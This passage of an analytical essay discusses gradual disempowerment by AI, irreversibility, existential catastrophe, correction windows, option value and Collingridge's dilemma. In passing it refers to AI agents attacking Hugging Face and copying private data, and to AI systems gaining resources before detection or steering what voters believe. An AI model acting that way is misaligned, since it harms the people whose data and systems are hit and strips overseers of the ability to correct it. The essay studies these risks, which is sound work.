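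She can also tell whether she has arrived, but people can't check the results of everything they might delegate. The same entry quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can't tell an honest candidate from one who merely interviews well. The objection also applies only to owners, and a warehouse worker doesn't own the software that replaces him. Ownership doesn't guarantee lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Those entrepreneurs were people, though, so the example is only weak evidence that owners would lose power to AI.

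Governments can weaken the third premise by changing the rules of competition. Child labor laws prevent any factory from undercutting its rivals by employing children, and a law could likewise reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues propose such laws but expect them to be stopgaps. Companies will try harder to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind.

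The fourth premise is that people won't push back hard enough. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, treat the public as onlookers and assume that AI spreads fairly uniformly around the world. He points out that people often resist disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have used strikes to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

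This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest. They think AI surveillance and automated security forces could stop unrest before it put real pressure on a government. Jedlička also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. But he is right that the mechanism is underspecified, since Kulveit and colleagues don't say how much resistance would stop it, or why resistance should fail everywhere. Timing probably matters a great deal, because a strike hardly affects an employer who has already replaced the strikers.

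Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the fifth premise with the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so the example also counts against the premise. The state can correct the economy as well as be corrupted by it, so defending the premise requires a reason to expect corruption to win. The best available reason is that the government in the earlier example would have to take on the companies that fund nearly all of its budget, whereas the governments that took on tobacco companies got most of their income elsewhere.

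Voters and shareholders may keep their formal powers and use them, but how much this helps depends on whether they also have real authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal from real authority in 1997. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains that real authority goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative. If an AI system chooses which options a minister sees and how to describe them, it has much of the real authority even though she signs every decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that companies may keep people in such arrangements merely to take the blame when something goes wrong.

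Christiano goes further and imagines generals whose automated forces ignore their orders. In a comment on his post, Carl Shulman objected that readers might overlook the role of force in such scenarios, because any effective army would by then be robotic. This suggests a limit to the gradual argument, since an elected government can send the police and the army to close a company or seize a data centre as long as people still staff them. Voters' formal authority is in much greater danger once the government has automated those forces too.

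### Whether a series of choices can be a loss of control

Researchers classify gradual disempowerment in different ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls it "gradual loss of control", whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, has a separate category for people who lose agency by delegating decisions. Stix and colleagues define loss of control as requiring a malfunction, which excludes a handover in which every system works. Such a handover can qualify under Chin and colleagues' wider definition, because people may no longer be able to set and reach goals. Gradual disempowerment also resembles passive loss of control, but it could happen even if people checked every system carefully, because they could still lose influence once nobody needed them.

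People can lose control even when they choose every step, as a gambler can choose each bet and still lose control of his gambling. With AI, different people would also be making the choices. Each company would decide to replace its own staff, but nobody would decide that the whole country should live without wages, much as no single driver decided that society should depend on cars.

People often delegate without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option to replace whoever does the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way back.

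Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. These figures would measure how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they had lost control. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

An unwelcome order would be more informative, as with a parliament and its army. Suppose voters in the imaginary country elect a government that promises to return half of the welfare offices to human staff. If the government does so, even at great expense, the country had only delegated the work. A high cost alone might just be lock-in. But if successive governments win on this promise and none can keep it, because nobody remembers how to do the work and the AI companies can veto the budget, people have lost control of that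 part of the state.

One broken promise would be weak evidence, since democracies often failed to deliver popular policies long before AI. Researchers would need to compare governments, which the uneven spread of AI that Jedlička expects could make possible. If governments whose revenue shifted from wages to AI became less responsive to voters, while those that still relied on wages didn't change, the fourth premise would have real support. If both groups stayed equally responsive, the premise would look doubtful.

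Even this comparison works only if voters keep asking for things that institutions don't want to give them. Christiano and Kulveit et al. worry that AI will shape what people read and believe. Voters might then stop asking, and it would be hard to tell whether they had lost control or were simply content.

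## Recoverable and unrecoverable failures

Voters who are content to let AI run their welfare offices may later change their minds. They will have lost less if they can still take the offices back, even slowly and at great expense, than if the change is irreversible.

Scientists use the word "irreversible" loosely. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 articles in which one of these concepts was important and found that about three-quarters never defined it. Taken literally, the word covers everything. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that time runs in only one direction, so someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon forever. Permanence also isn't always a reason to worry, since losing a wisdom tooth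 is permanent but few people take special precautions to prevent it.

### Four things people call irreversible

Some physical changes cannot be reversed at all, and the extinction of a species is the usual example. Buhr and colleagues call this categorical irreversibility, to distinguish it from changes that are irreversible only on a timescale people care about. They cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that use an "ethical" time horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years and a "political" one of less than a century. If an ice sheet took 3,000 years to grow back, its loss would be irreversible on the political horizon but not on an ethical horizon of 10,000 years.

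In other cases people could reverse a change, but it would cost too much. Whether the cost is too high depends on who pays. A village may never have the money to clean up a poisoned well, even though the national government could easily pay for it.

A decision can also become impossible to revoke because no institution has the power to revoke it, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. Everyone who downloaded the weights could delete their copies quickly and easily, but no court or company can make them all do so.

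Finally, people may suffer a harm that nothing makes up for. A court can quash a wrongful conviction and the government can pay compensation, but the prisoner doesn't get back 20 years of his life. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if the available remedies aren't enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether the remedies are enough.

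*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and defines it as the ability "to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility declines from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. A change's place on this scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke and whether anything can substitute for what people have lost.

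Suppose a flood destroys a town's medieval bridge and the council builds a concrete one. The new bridge does the same job for drivers, but no replacement will satisfy residents who loved the old one. Verbruggen would say that drivers give more weight to the bridge's function and these residents to its identity. Once people decide how much a substitute counts, they can measure how revocable a decision is by the cost of undoing it, which changes over time. But he warns that cost-benefit analysis works poorly in complex cases, where the trade-offs can't be measured in money. His definition also suits a power grid better than a person, because replacing someone who has died doesn't reverse the death.

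Sunstein thinks environmentalists mean two different things when they call a harm irreversible. One idea comes from economics. If people don't yet know how much damage a change will do, it is worth paying something to keep the option of avoiding it, just as people pay to preserve a wilderness they may never visit. The other comes from ethics. If tigers die out, money can't replace them, because people value tigers in a different way from money. This rules out treating a species, a friendship or a child as equivalent to some number of dollars, but it doesn't make tigers infinitely valuable or determine how much a government should spend on them. Sunstein finds the economic idea more useful for climate change and the ethical one more useful for extinction.

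### Losing something and losing the ability to correct

Suppose a country's fishing fleet wipes out a species of cod. That loss is permanent, but parliament can still ban the nets before the fleet wipes out the herring too. Now suppose the fishing companies obtain a permanent veto over fishing law while the sea is still full. The country hasn't lost any species, but parliament can no longer restrict fishing without the companies' consent.

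Both failures are unrecoverable. The damage in the cod's case is limited to the cod and whatever depended on them. The damage from the veto depends on how the companies use it. They may do very little with it, or they may empty the sea. Stix and colleagues' persistence axis doesn't capture the veto, because the veto hasn't yet caused any harm that could be interrupted.

Many failures are also recoverable for some people and not for others. If a bank's software wrongly freezes accounts for a week, the bank will recover, but a customer who loses the house she was about to buy may not. Calling a failure recoverable therefore makes sense only if one says who can recover what.

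### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for a failure that ruins the future of humanity as a whole. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys definitions of the term. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2020 Toby Ord shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys potential.

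Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, because humanity could survive in a state about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

Extinction isn't always a catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the worry is that it will die out early. If humans evolved into a different intelligent species, nothing of value would have to be lost. Some philosophers doubt that early extinction would be very bad, for example because they care much more about preventing suffering than creating happiness. But they might still consider a permanent world dictatorship a catastrophe.

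The word "potential" is also ambiguous. It could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this definition with a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has only about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humans die out. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost no potential in this sense, yet the takeover surely counts as a catastrophe.

Greaves therefore prefers a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

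E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

Here V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

To apply this to the dictatorship, let extinction be worth 0 and the expected value of the future before the takeover be 100. Suppose the future is worth 5 if the regime lasts and 100 if people overthrow it, and the chance of overthrow is 1%. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The loss is 94.05, which is more than 90% of the original value, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite the 1% chance of escape.

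An existential catastrophe in this sense can be recoverable, because Greaves's formula measures how bad humanity's prospects have become, and terrible prospects can still include a chance of recovery. If people did overthrow the regime, they would have recovered from an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests describing this as an existential catastrophe followed by its opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe".

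It can also be hard to say when the catastrophe happens. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows this. The public keeps hoping to overthrow it until someone discovers the truth. Given what the public knows, the expected value of the future collapses on the day of the discovery, even though the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover.

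Greaves's solution is to count only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. The discovery isn't a catastrophe, because it doesn't make the regime any more permanent. A loss of control over AI might likewise become unrecoverable long before anyone had evidence of it, so the absence of alarm would be weak evidence that people could still correct course.

### A terrible war and a comfortable tutelage

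Suppose a war kills five million people in a country of 50 million. Within 30 years the country is as rich and as populous as before, because its courts, schools, tax offices and parliament survived and could end the war, rebuild and change the policies that had led to it. Children born since the war don't replace the dead, so the war was still unrecoverable for the five million killed and for many who loved them. By Greaves's formula, the war falls far short of an existential catastrophe, unless it also ruined the prospects of later generations. The EA Forum wiki entry *Existential catastrophe* distinguishes even the collapse of civilisation from an existential catastrophe.

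This result is uncomfortable because "recoverable" can sound like "tolerable". A government that cared only about whether its institutions survived might accept millions of deaths too easily. Greaves gives a more extreme example, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. This could be as bad as extinction even though humanity recovers completely. Greaves notes that philosophers might want to exclude this case from the definition by requiring permanence, since the realistic cases all involve lasting losses. Excluding it wouldn't make it less terrible, though. People therefore have to judge how severe a failure is separately from whether they will get another chance after it.

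Permanent but comfortable rule by AI raises the opposite problem. Suppose AI systems run the world and look after everyone well. People are healthy and free to travel, paint and raise children, but neither they nor their descendants can ever dismiss or overrule the systems. On Verbruggen's definition there may be nothing to restore, because society functions well. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what makes a future valuable. This future could be nearly as good as any other if only welfare counts, but it may have lost much of its value if self-government counts too. Greaves notes that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle qualify as an existential catastrophe.

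The tutelage is unrecoverable in either case, and Sunstein's two ideas help explain why even contented people have lost something. They have lost the option of changing their rulers, which is valuable even if they never use it, because the systems might start to treat them worse or make a serious mistake. They have also lost self-government, and comfort doesn't make up for that loss to someone who values self-government for its own sake. Someone who thinks only welfare matters can dismiss the loss of self-government, but she should still care about the lost option unless she is certain the systems will never fail.

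### The correction window

Whether people can recover often depends on how fast they act. The correction window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harm and the point after which nobody can correct it. A rough test, which none of these authors proposes and which simplifies a great deal, compares the window with four delays. A failure is recoverable if

time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < correction window

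People have to notice the harm, find its cause, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose an AI agent updates a country's land registry and starts occasionally entering the wrong owner. The registry keeps each backup for 90 days, so officials lose their last clean copy 90 days after the first error. They notice the problem after 40 days, when a family can't sell its house. They need 20 days to trace the errors to the agent, 15 to agree to close the registry, and 5 to restore the clean copy and re-enter the genuine sales. That makes 80 days in total, which leaves 10 to spare.

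If the registry kept backups for only 60 days, it would lose the last clean copy on the day officials identified the agent as the cause. They could no longer restore the records cheaply from a backup, but they might still be able to rebuild them from paper deeds, over several years and at enormous expense.

Averages can be misleading here. Suppose officials notice such errors after 20 days half the time and after 60 days the other half. The average is still 40 days, but the total is now either 60 or 100 days, so they miss the 90-day window half the time.

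The test also shows where people can save the most time. Officials would save two and a half days by restoring the records twice as fast, but they might notice the errors a month earlier if they checked a random sample of entries against paper deeds every week.

In real incidents, the stages can overlap, and defenders can sometimes act before they know who is responsible. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, a week before OpenAI told it whose they were. One incident can also have several windows. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers after the attack, but it could not ensure that nobody would ever use the private data the agents had copied. A window can also shrink if an agent deletes the backups, or grow if an official keeps a copy offline.

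The test's biggest weakness is that people seldom know how long the window for recovery is. The registry can check its backup schedule, but a society has no similar record of how long it has before people forget how to run its welfare offices.

### What a way back is worth

Economists have a method for calculating the value of avoiding an irreversible commitment. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest when nobody yet knew the full costs and benefits. Logging can't be undone, so only preserving the forest keeps both options open. As Sunstein explains, Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to account for the options it destroys.

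The OECD credits them and the economist Claude Henry, who also wrote in 1974, with the idea of quasi-option value. This is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Suppose a government can deploy an AI system in its hospitals now or wait a year. Using the system during the first year is worth 4 units of benefit. After the first year, the system will bring a gain of 10 units if it is sound (a 60% chance) or a loss of 20 if it has a hidden flaw (a 40% chance). The government will know whether the system is flawed by the end of the first year.

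| Choice | First year | Later, if sound (0.6) | Later, if flawed (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 4 | 10 | −20 | 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if sound | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if flawed | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

If the government can't withdraw the system and ignores the chance to learn, it will deploy now, because 2 is better than nothing. But waiting and learning is worth 6, because the government gives up 4 in the first year but avoids deploying a flawed system. If it waited without learning, it would expect to lose 2 by deploying later, so it would never deploy and would get 0. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 6 − 0 = 6.

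If the government can withdraw a flawed system before it does any damage, deploying now is the best choice. That ability is worth 8, the difference between 10 and 2.

In practice, withdrawal might fail or come after the correction window has closed. If it works with probability q, deploying now is worth 2 + 8q, which is better than waiting only if q is more than one half. If withdrawal always works but costs c, deploying now is worth 10 − 0.4c, which is better than waiting only if c is less than 10. Bocconi University makes a similar point about oil drilling in its summary of a study on the timing of regulation. Regulators gain flexibility by letting a project go ahead with an option to shut it down, provided the reversal isn't prohibitively expensive. But the study also found that companies may not start valuable projects if they fear a costly reversal.

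The argument for waiting depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, people may learn about some flaws only by using the system. If the government learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth 2, even if the system can't be withdrawn.

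A trial in one hospital could reveal many flaws with little harm, but not a flaw that appears only when thousands of hospitals depend on the system. This is one reason some researchers worry that people will have to get the most dangerous systems right on the first critical try.

Waiting can cause irreversible harm too. Sunstein stresses that either choice can often cause such losses. For example, efforts to cut greenhouse gases may lead countries to build more nuclear power stations, which also carry irreversible risks. Similarly, a patient who dies this year because her hospital had no AI system to spot a tumour cannot benefit from what is learned next year. Irreversibility justifies giving up some benefit to stay flexible, but the loss can be too great. If the first year's use were worth 9 instead of 4, deploying with no way to withdraw would be worth 7, and waiting would be a mistake.

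The calculation also puts lives, money and everything else on one scale, contrary to Sunstein's ethical idea. It is most useful for showing how much the ability to withdraw matters, and least useful when the possible loss is something like self-government.

### What stopping an AI system would require

To withdraw an AI system, people have to know that something is wrong, find every running copy, have the authority to stop them all and be able to manage without the service. Then they have to remove whatever the system left behind. In July, OpenAI took four more days to find one version it had missed, even though the models were on its own machines.

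Somani and colleagues found gaps that would lengthen most of these delays. Detection is likely to be slow because researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on how safeguards would interact with those abilities. The lack of clear thresholds for an emergency response may slow decisions. Ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection are essential to the response but may not be enough.

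Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Late detection would then leave less time to respond and make the remaining steps harder. The four delays in the simple test would no longer be independent, and a week's delay at the start could do much more harm than a week's delay at the end.

Several of Somani and colleagues' recommendations would save time. Regular training exercises could speed up decisions, and tracking computing resources could help investigators find where a system is running. They also want governments to set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. These measures could reveal hidden problems sooner, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the staff who saw the warning signs in June didn't realise how serious they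 were.

Officials would also need to know when they were running out of time to reverse a failure. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about its five-level scale of warning signs, Ritika Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 4, she says, that ability "may start to break down". This would be a useful dividing line, but the scale's written criteria put the Hugging Face attack at Level 4 even though the two companies could end it.

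### Prevention, response and resilience

Stopping a system is only one layer of defence. In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided defences against human extinction into prevention, response and resilience, and the same division works for smaller disasters. Prevention keeps a failure from starting, for example by never giving an AI agent access to the power grid. Response keeps it from growing, for example by cutting off the agent's access. Resilience helps people survive and rebuild if the response fails, for example because engineers can still run the grid by hand.

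Suppose there is a 10% chance that prevention fails, a 20% chance that the response then fails, and a 5% chance that resilience fails after that. The chance of an unrecoverable disaster is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the chance of disaster, so a cheap improvement in resilience can be worth as much as an expensive one in prevention.

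With AI, the layers may fail together. If the same model runs the grid, monitors it for faults and advises the emergency services, one flaw could both cause a failure and disable the response. If the response always failed in such cases, the chance of disaster would be 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.005, five times as high.

Resilience can help even when no one understands what went wrong. Engineers who can run a power grid by hand are useful after a storm or an AI failure, though they would be less help if the AI kept working against them while they rebuilt. Resilience is also hard to maintain when people are comfortable letting AI run things, because nothing breaks and they gradually lose the skills they would need to take over.

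## Why technologies become harder to correct as they spread

People who have forgotten how to run a power grid by hand will find it hard to give up the AI system that runs it. Most successful technologies create some dependence of this kind, often before anyone has good evidence of the harm they do.

Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can change a new technology fairly easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This lengthens two of the four delays that use up a correction window, because harm is slow to detect while a technology is new and slow to act on once the technology is established.

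### Dust from the motor car

Collingridge's best-known example is an early British Royal Commission on motor cars. He wrote that it considered the most serious problem with cars to be the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could already see the dust and do something about it, but he thought nobody could have predicted the car's worse effects with enough confidence to justify controls.

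The records only partly support this story. According to The Gazette (1905), the king appointed the commission in September 1905 and gave it five questions, none of which mentioned dust. It reported in July 1906. The main recommendations in The Spectator (1906) include replacing the general speed limit of 20 miles an hour with a limit of 12 in towns, villages and dangerous places, and spending car taxes on better roads. Dust isn't on the list, but Cunnane's *Royal conclusions* counts 24 proposals in all, so the list is incomplete.

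Dust made cars unpopular. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) reported that an Automobile Club official named it as the chief cause of ill feeling. In a House of Lords debate in Hansard (1908), Lord Willoughby quoted the commission's finding that cars raised little dust below 10 miles an hour and far more between 12 and 20. A market gardener had told the commissioners that dust destroyed the value of his produce.

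But people also knew that cars killed. Lord Willoughby had found reports of 215 deaths in the newspapers of 1907. Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, replied that Britain had about 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles. If each went 100 miles a week, they covered more than 500 million miles a year. He thought the number of accidents was small in proportion. The two men's rough figures imply one death for every 2.4 million miles.

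They couldn't know how far cars would spread. Britain had only 8,000 at the start of the century and 21 million by the end, according to Tring Local History Museum's *Roads, and Those in Tring*. They also couldn't know that exhaust fumes form photochemical smog. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit identified the process in Los Angeles only in the 1950s, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Collingridge's example therefore works well for smog but poorly for road deaths.

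The debate also casts doubt on his claim that control is easy early on. Two years after the commission reported, Parliament still hadn't acted on its advice. Lord Willoughby complained that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them" and that drivers ignored the existing speed limit. Lord Montagu warned that drastic laws would hurt workers and investors in a struggling industry. Restricting 60,000 cars was already difficult, though surely easier than restricting 21 million.

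### When each user attracts the next

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become hard to dislodge even if nobody lobbies for it. His model depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. For example, more petrol cars lead to more petrol stations, which make a petrol car more useful.

Suppose people choose between technologies A and B, one person at a time and in random order. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

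8 + a > 10 + b

A must therefore lead by more than 2. At a lead of 3, she gets more from A than from B, as does everyone who already preferred A. Everyone then chooses A from that point on, and its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in: people would lose so much by leaving a technology that they keep it, even though they would not choose it if they were starting now.

Until one technology leads by 3, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. At a lead of exactly 2, the sums are equal, and we assume people stick with their favourite. On average it takes nine adopters to settle the market, and there is a one-in-four chance that the first three settle it. A and B are equally likely to win. Even someone who knew everybody's tastes couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order in which people would choose.

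With these numbers, society as a whole loses nothing, because half the people get their second choice whichever technology wins. But the losing technology may have had more room to improve. Suppose each adopter adds 2 to the value of B but still adds 1 to the value of A. If the first three people happen to prefer A, everyone will still choose A. After 100 adopters, the next person who prefers B gets 108 from A, but she would have got 210 from B if the other hundred had chosen it. Even someone who prefers A would have got 208 from B instead of 110 from A, but nobody finds this out because nobody has used B.

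The model also shows why late evidence of harm may not change what people do. With the original numbers, suppose scientists discover that A does 50 units of harm to each user. If only 10 people have adopted A, the next person who prefers it would get 20 − 50 = −30, so she chooses B. If 100 have adopted it, she gets 110 − 50 = 60 from A and only 8 from B, so she chooses A despite the harm. But if all 100 moved to B and she joined them, she would get 108. No one gains by switching alone, but a law or a common standard could move everyone to B together.

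If the harm falls on someone else, as the dust fell on people in roadside cottages, users may not count it at all.

Arthur's basic model exaggerates lock-in because a technology's value in it grows without limit as more people adopt it. If earlier adopters could add at most 1 in total, someone who prefers B would never get more than 9 from A. People who prefer B would therefore keep choosing it, and both technologies would survive.

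### Momentum and money

Arthur's model leaves out the engineers, factories and organisations that build up around a technology. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called their combined effect technological momentum. In 1969 he published a study of one case, the German chemical industry. Its engineers learned to combine hydrogen with other substances at high pressure, and during the First World War they used this method to make ammonia for explosives. After the war, the industry still had the plants and the specialists, so it used them to make methanol and later petrol from coal. Synthetic petrol cost far more than imported petrol, but by 1933 the chemical company IG Farben had invested so much in the process that it had a strong reason to accept a guaranteed price from the Nazi government.

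Hughes thought that as a technological system matures, society has less influence over it and it has more influence over society. But he thought a big enough shock could redirect even a mature system, despite its momentum.

Collingridge called a similar pattern in electricity planning the hedging circle. Planners fear blackouts, so they build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more electricity, which seems to prove the planners right. Saving energy then looks riskier than it is.

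The people who profit from a technology can also use political power to protect it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that an innovation's benefits are usually immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many. A car manufacturer can calculate what a new rule will cost it and has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. A cottager whose washing gets dusty from passing cars has much less at stake and fewer political connections.

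Interested parties can influence what people know as well as what they do. The same article describes Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that when nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimates, so officials allow too much fishing. Collingridge likewise thought that experts tend to be too optimistic about technologies when large organisations commission their work. This complicates his dilemma, because evidence of harm doesn't necessarily become clear with time if powerful people would lose from it.

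The way to correct a widespread technology depends on what keeps it in use. A hospital that keeps a flawed AI system because every other hospital uses it could drop the system if the others did too. If it keeps the system because its doctors can no longer do the work themselves, it has to train doctors first. If the supplier has persuaded the health ministry to require the system, the ministry has to change its policy.

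### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Economists disagree about how often lock-in leaves people with an inferior technology. The standard example, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard. The layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriters' metal bars jammed easily. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that people were still using QWERTY long after a better layout existed. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1936, and became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

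In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments and evidence that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was involved in them. In a 1956 study for the American government, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on their old one. Other research suggested that his keyboard's advantage was small.

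Suppose Dvorak eventually makes typists 4% faster, and retraining takes 100 hours. Someone who types eight hours a day would save about 20 minutes daily, so she would need more than 300 working days to recover the time. Someone who types one hour a day would need about ten years. Staying with QWERTY may be sensible for both of them, even if they would choose Dvorak when starting from scratch.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a much better technology is available, someone can usually make money by helping people switch. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, an employer could have profited by retraining its own typists without waiting for anyone else.

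The modest version of the lock-in claim still holds despite this criticism. Early accidents can settle a standard, and switching later can cost more than it is worth. QWERTY is poor evidence for the stronger claim that markets often get stuck with much worse technologies. But Liebowitz and Margolis's reply is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. An employer loses money when typing is slow and so has a reason to fix it. A driver has no such financial reason to reduce the dust his car raises, because the harm falls on the cottagers beside the road.

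### Choosing technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and choose technologies that make them easy to correct, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve his dilemma. Genus and Stirling set out his criteria. People should be able to discover and fix errors quickly, and a wrong choice should make little difference to the final result. The control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy after a bad decision, should also be low. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, a technology with low fixed costs is safer, because people lose less if they abandon it. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep alternatives available so that they never depend on one technology.

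David Collingridge treated long construction times, large units, heavy investment and a need for special infrastructure as signs that a technology is inflexible. He found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Such projects may be economical if the original decision was right, but they are very expensive to correct if it was wrong.

For example, suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. It can build one large power station for $5 billion or 20 small ones for $300 million each, or $6 billion in total. If the forecast is right, the large station saves $1 billion. If demand is only half as high, the region can stop after ten small stations, having spent $3 billion. With a probability *p* of low demand, the small stations cost 6 − 3*p* billion dollars on average, so they are cheaper if *p* is more than one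 third. As with quasi-option value, it can be worth paying extra to be able to stop. But planners have to notice the low demand in time and be willing to cancel the remaining stations.

Collingridge went further and said people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. This seems too strict, because some technologies do little good on a small scale. A sewer system that serves one house in ten, for example, won't stop cholera. He also wanted technology to develop through cooperation among groups that each have a veto. Although vetoes can prevent reckless expansion, they can also block corrections, and a car industry with a veto over speed limits would probably have used it to block them. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give weaker groups real influence.

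AI systems vary widely on Collingridge's criteria. A developer can easily correct or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, at least until customers depend on it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Even when a system is easy to correct, that is of little use if errors stay hidden, as the Medicare breach did.

### Early warnings and late controls

The harms of a new technology are sometimes familiar. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Engineers can measure the gases a new type of engine emits, and they already know what many of those gases do to lungs. The article finds that disputes are slowest and most bitter when the way of causing harm is newly discovered, as with smog, whether or not the technology itself is new.

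Controls can also work well on an established technology. Coal power is among the most entrenched technologies, yet the article cites estimates that tighter controls cut deaths from respiratory illness due to American coal plants from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, a fall of 44%. The country didn't have to give up coal or rebuild its grid to achieve this.

The dust nuisance was also fairly easy to correct. In 1908 Lord Willoughby dismissed tarred roads as impracticable because they were expensive and steel-studded tyres would wear through them. Lord Montagu, who had seen dustless surfaces in Hampshire villages, correctly thought a solution was near. The solution did not require slowing cars down. It also made roads smoother, so driving became faster and more pleasant, which helped cars to spread.

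Sometimes strong control makes up for poor knowledge. Nobody can fully calculate the risks of a nuclear power station, but there are relatively few stations, trained organisations run them, and engineers can add several independent layers of protection. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a leading example of his dilemma, yet the article calls its safety record a remarkable success. It puts the radiation deaths from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima at or near zero, and the eventual toll from Chernobyl at about 4,000. This record only partly answers Collingridge, because engineers built in many of the precautions from the start, and he also complained that nuclear power is slow and expensive to change, which a good safety record doesn't address.

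The article also admits that letting harm grow and catching up later counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving" and no damage becomes irreversible in the meantime.

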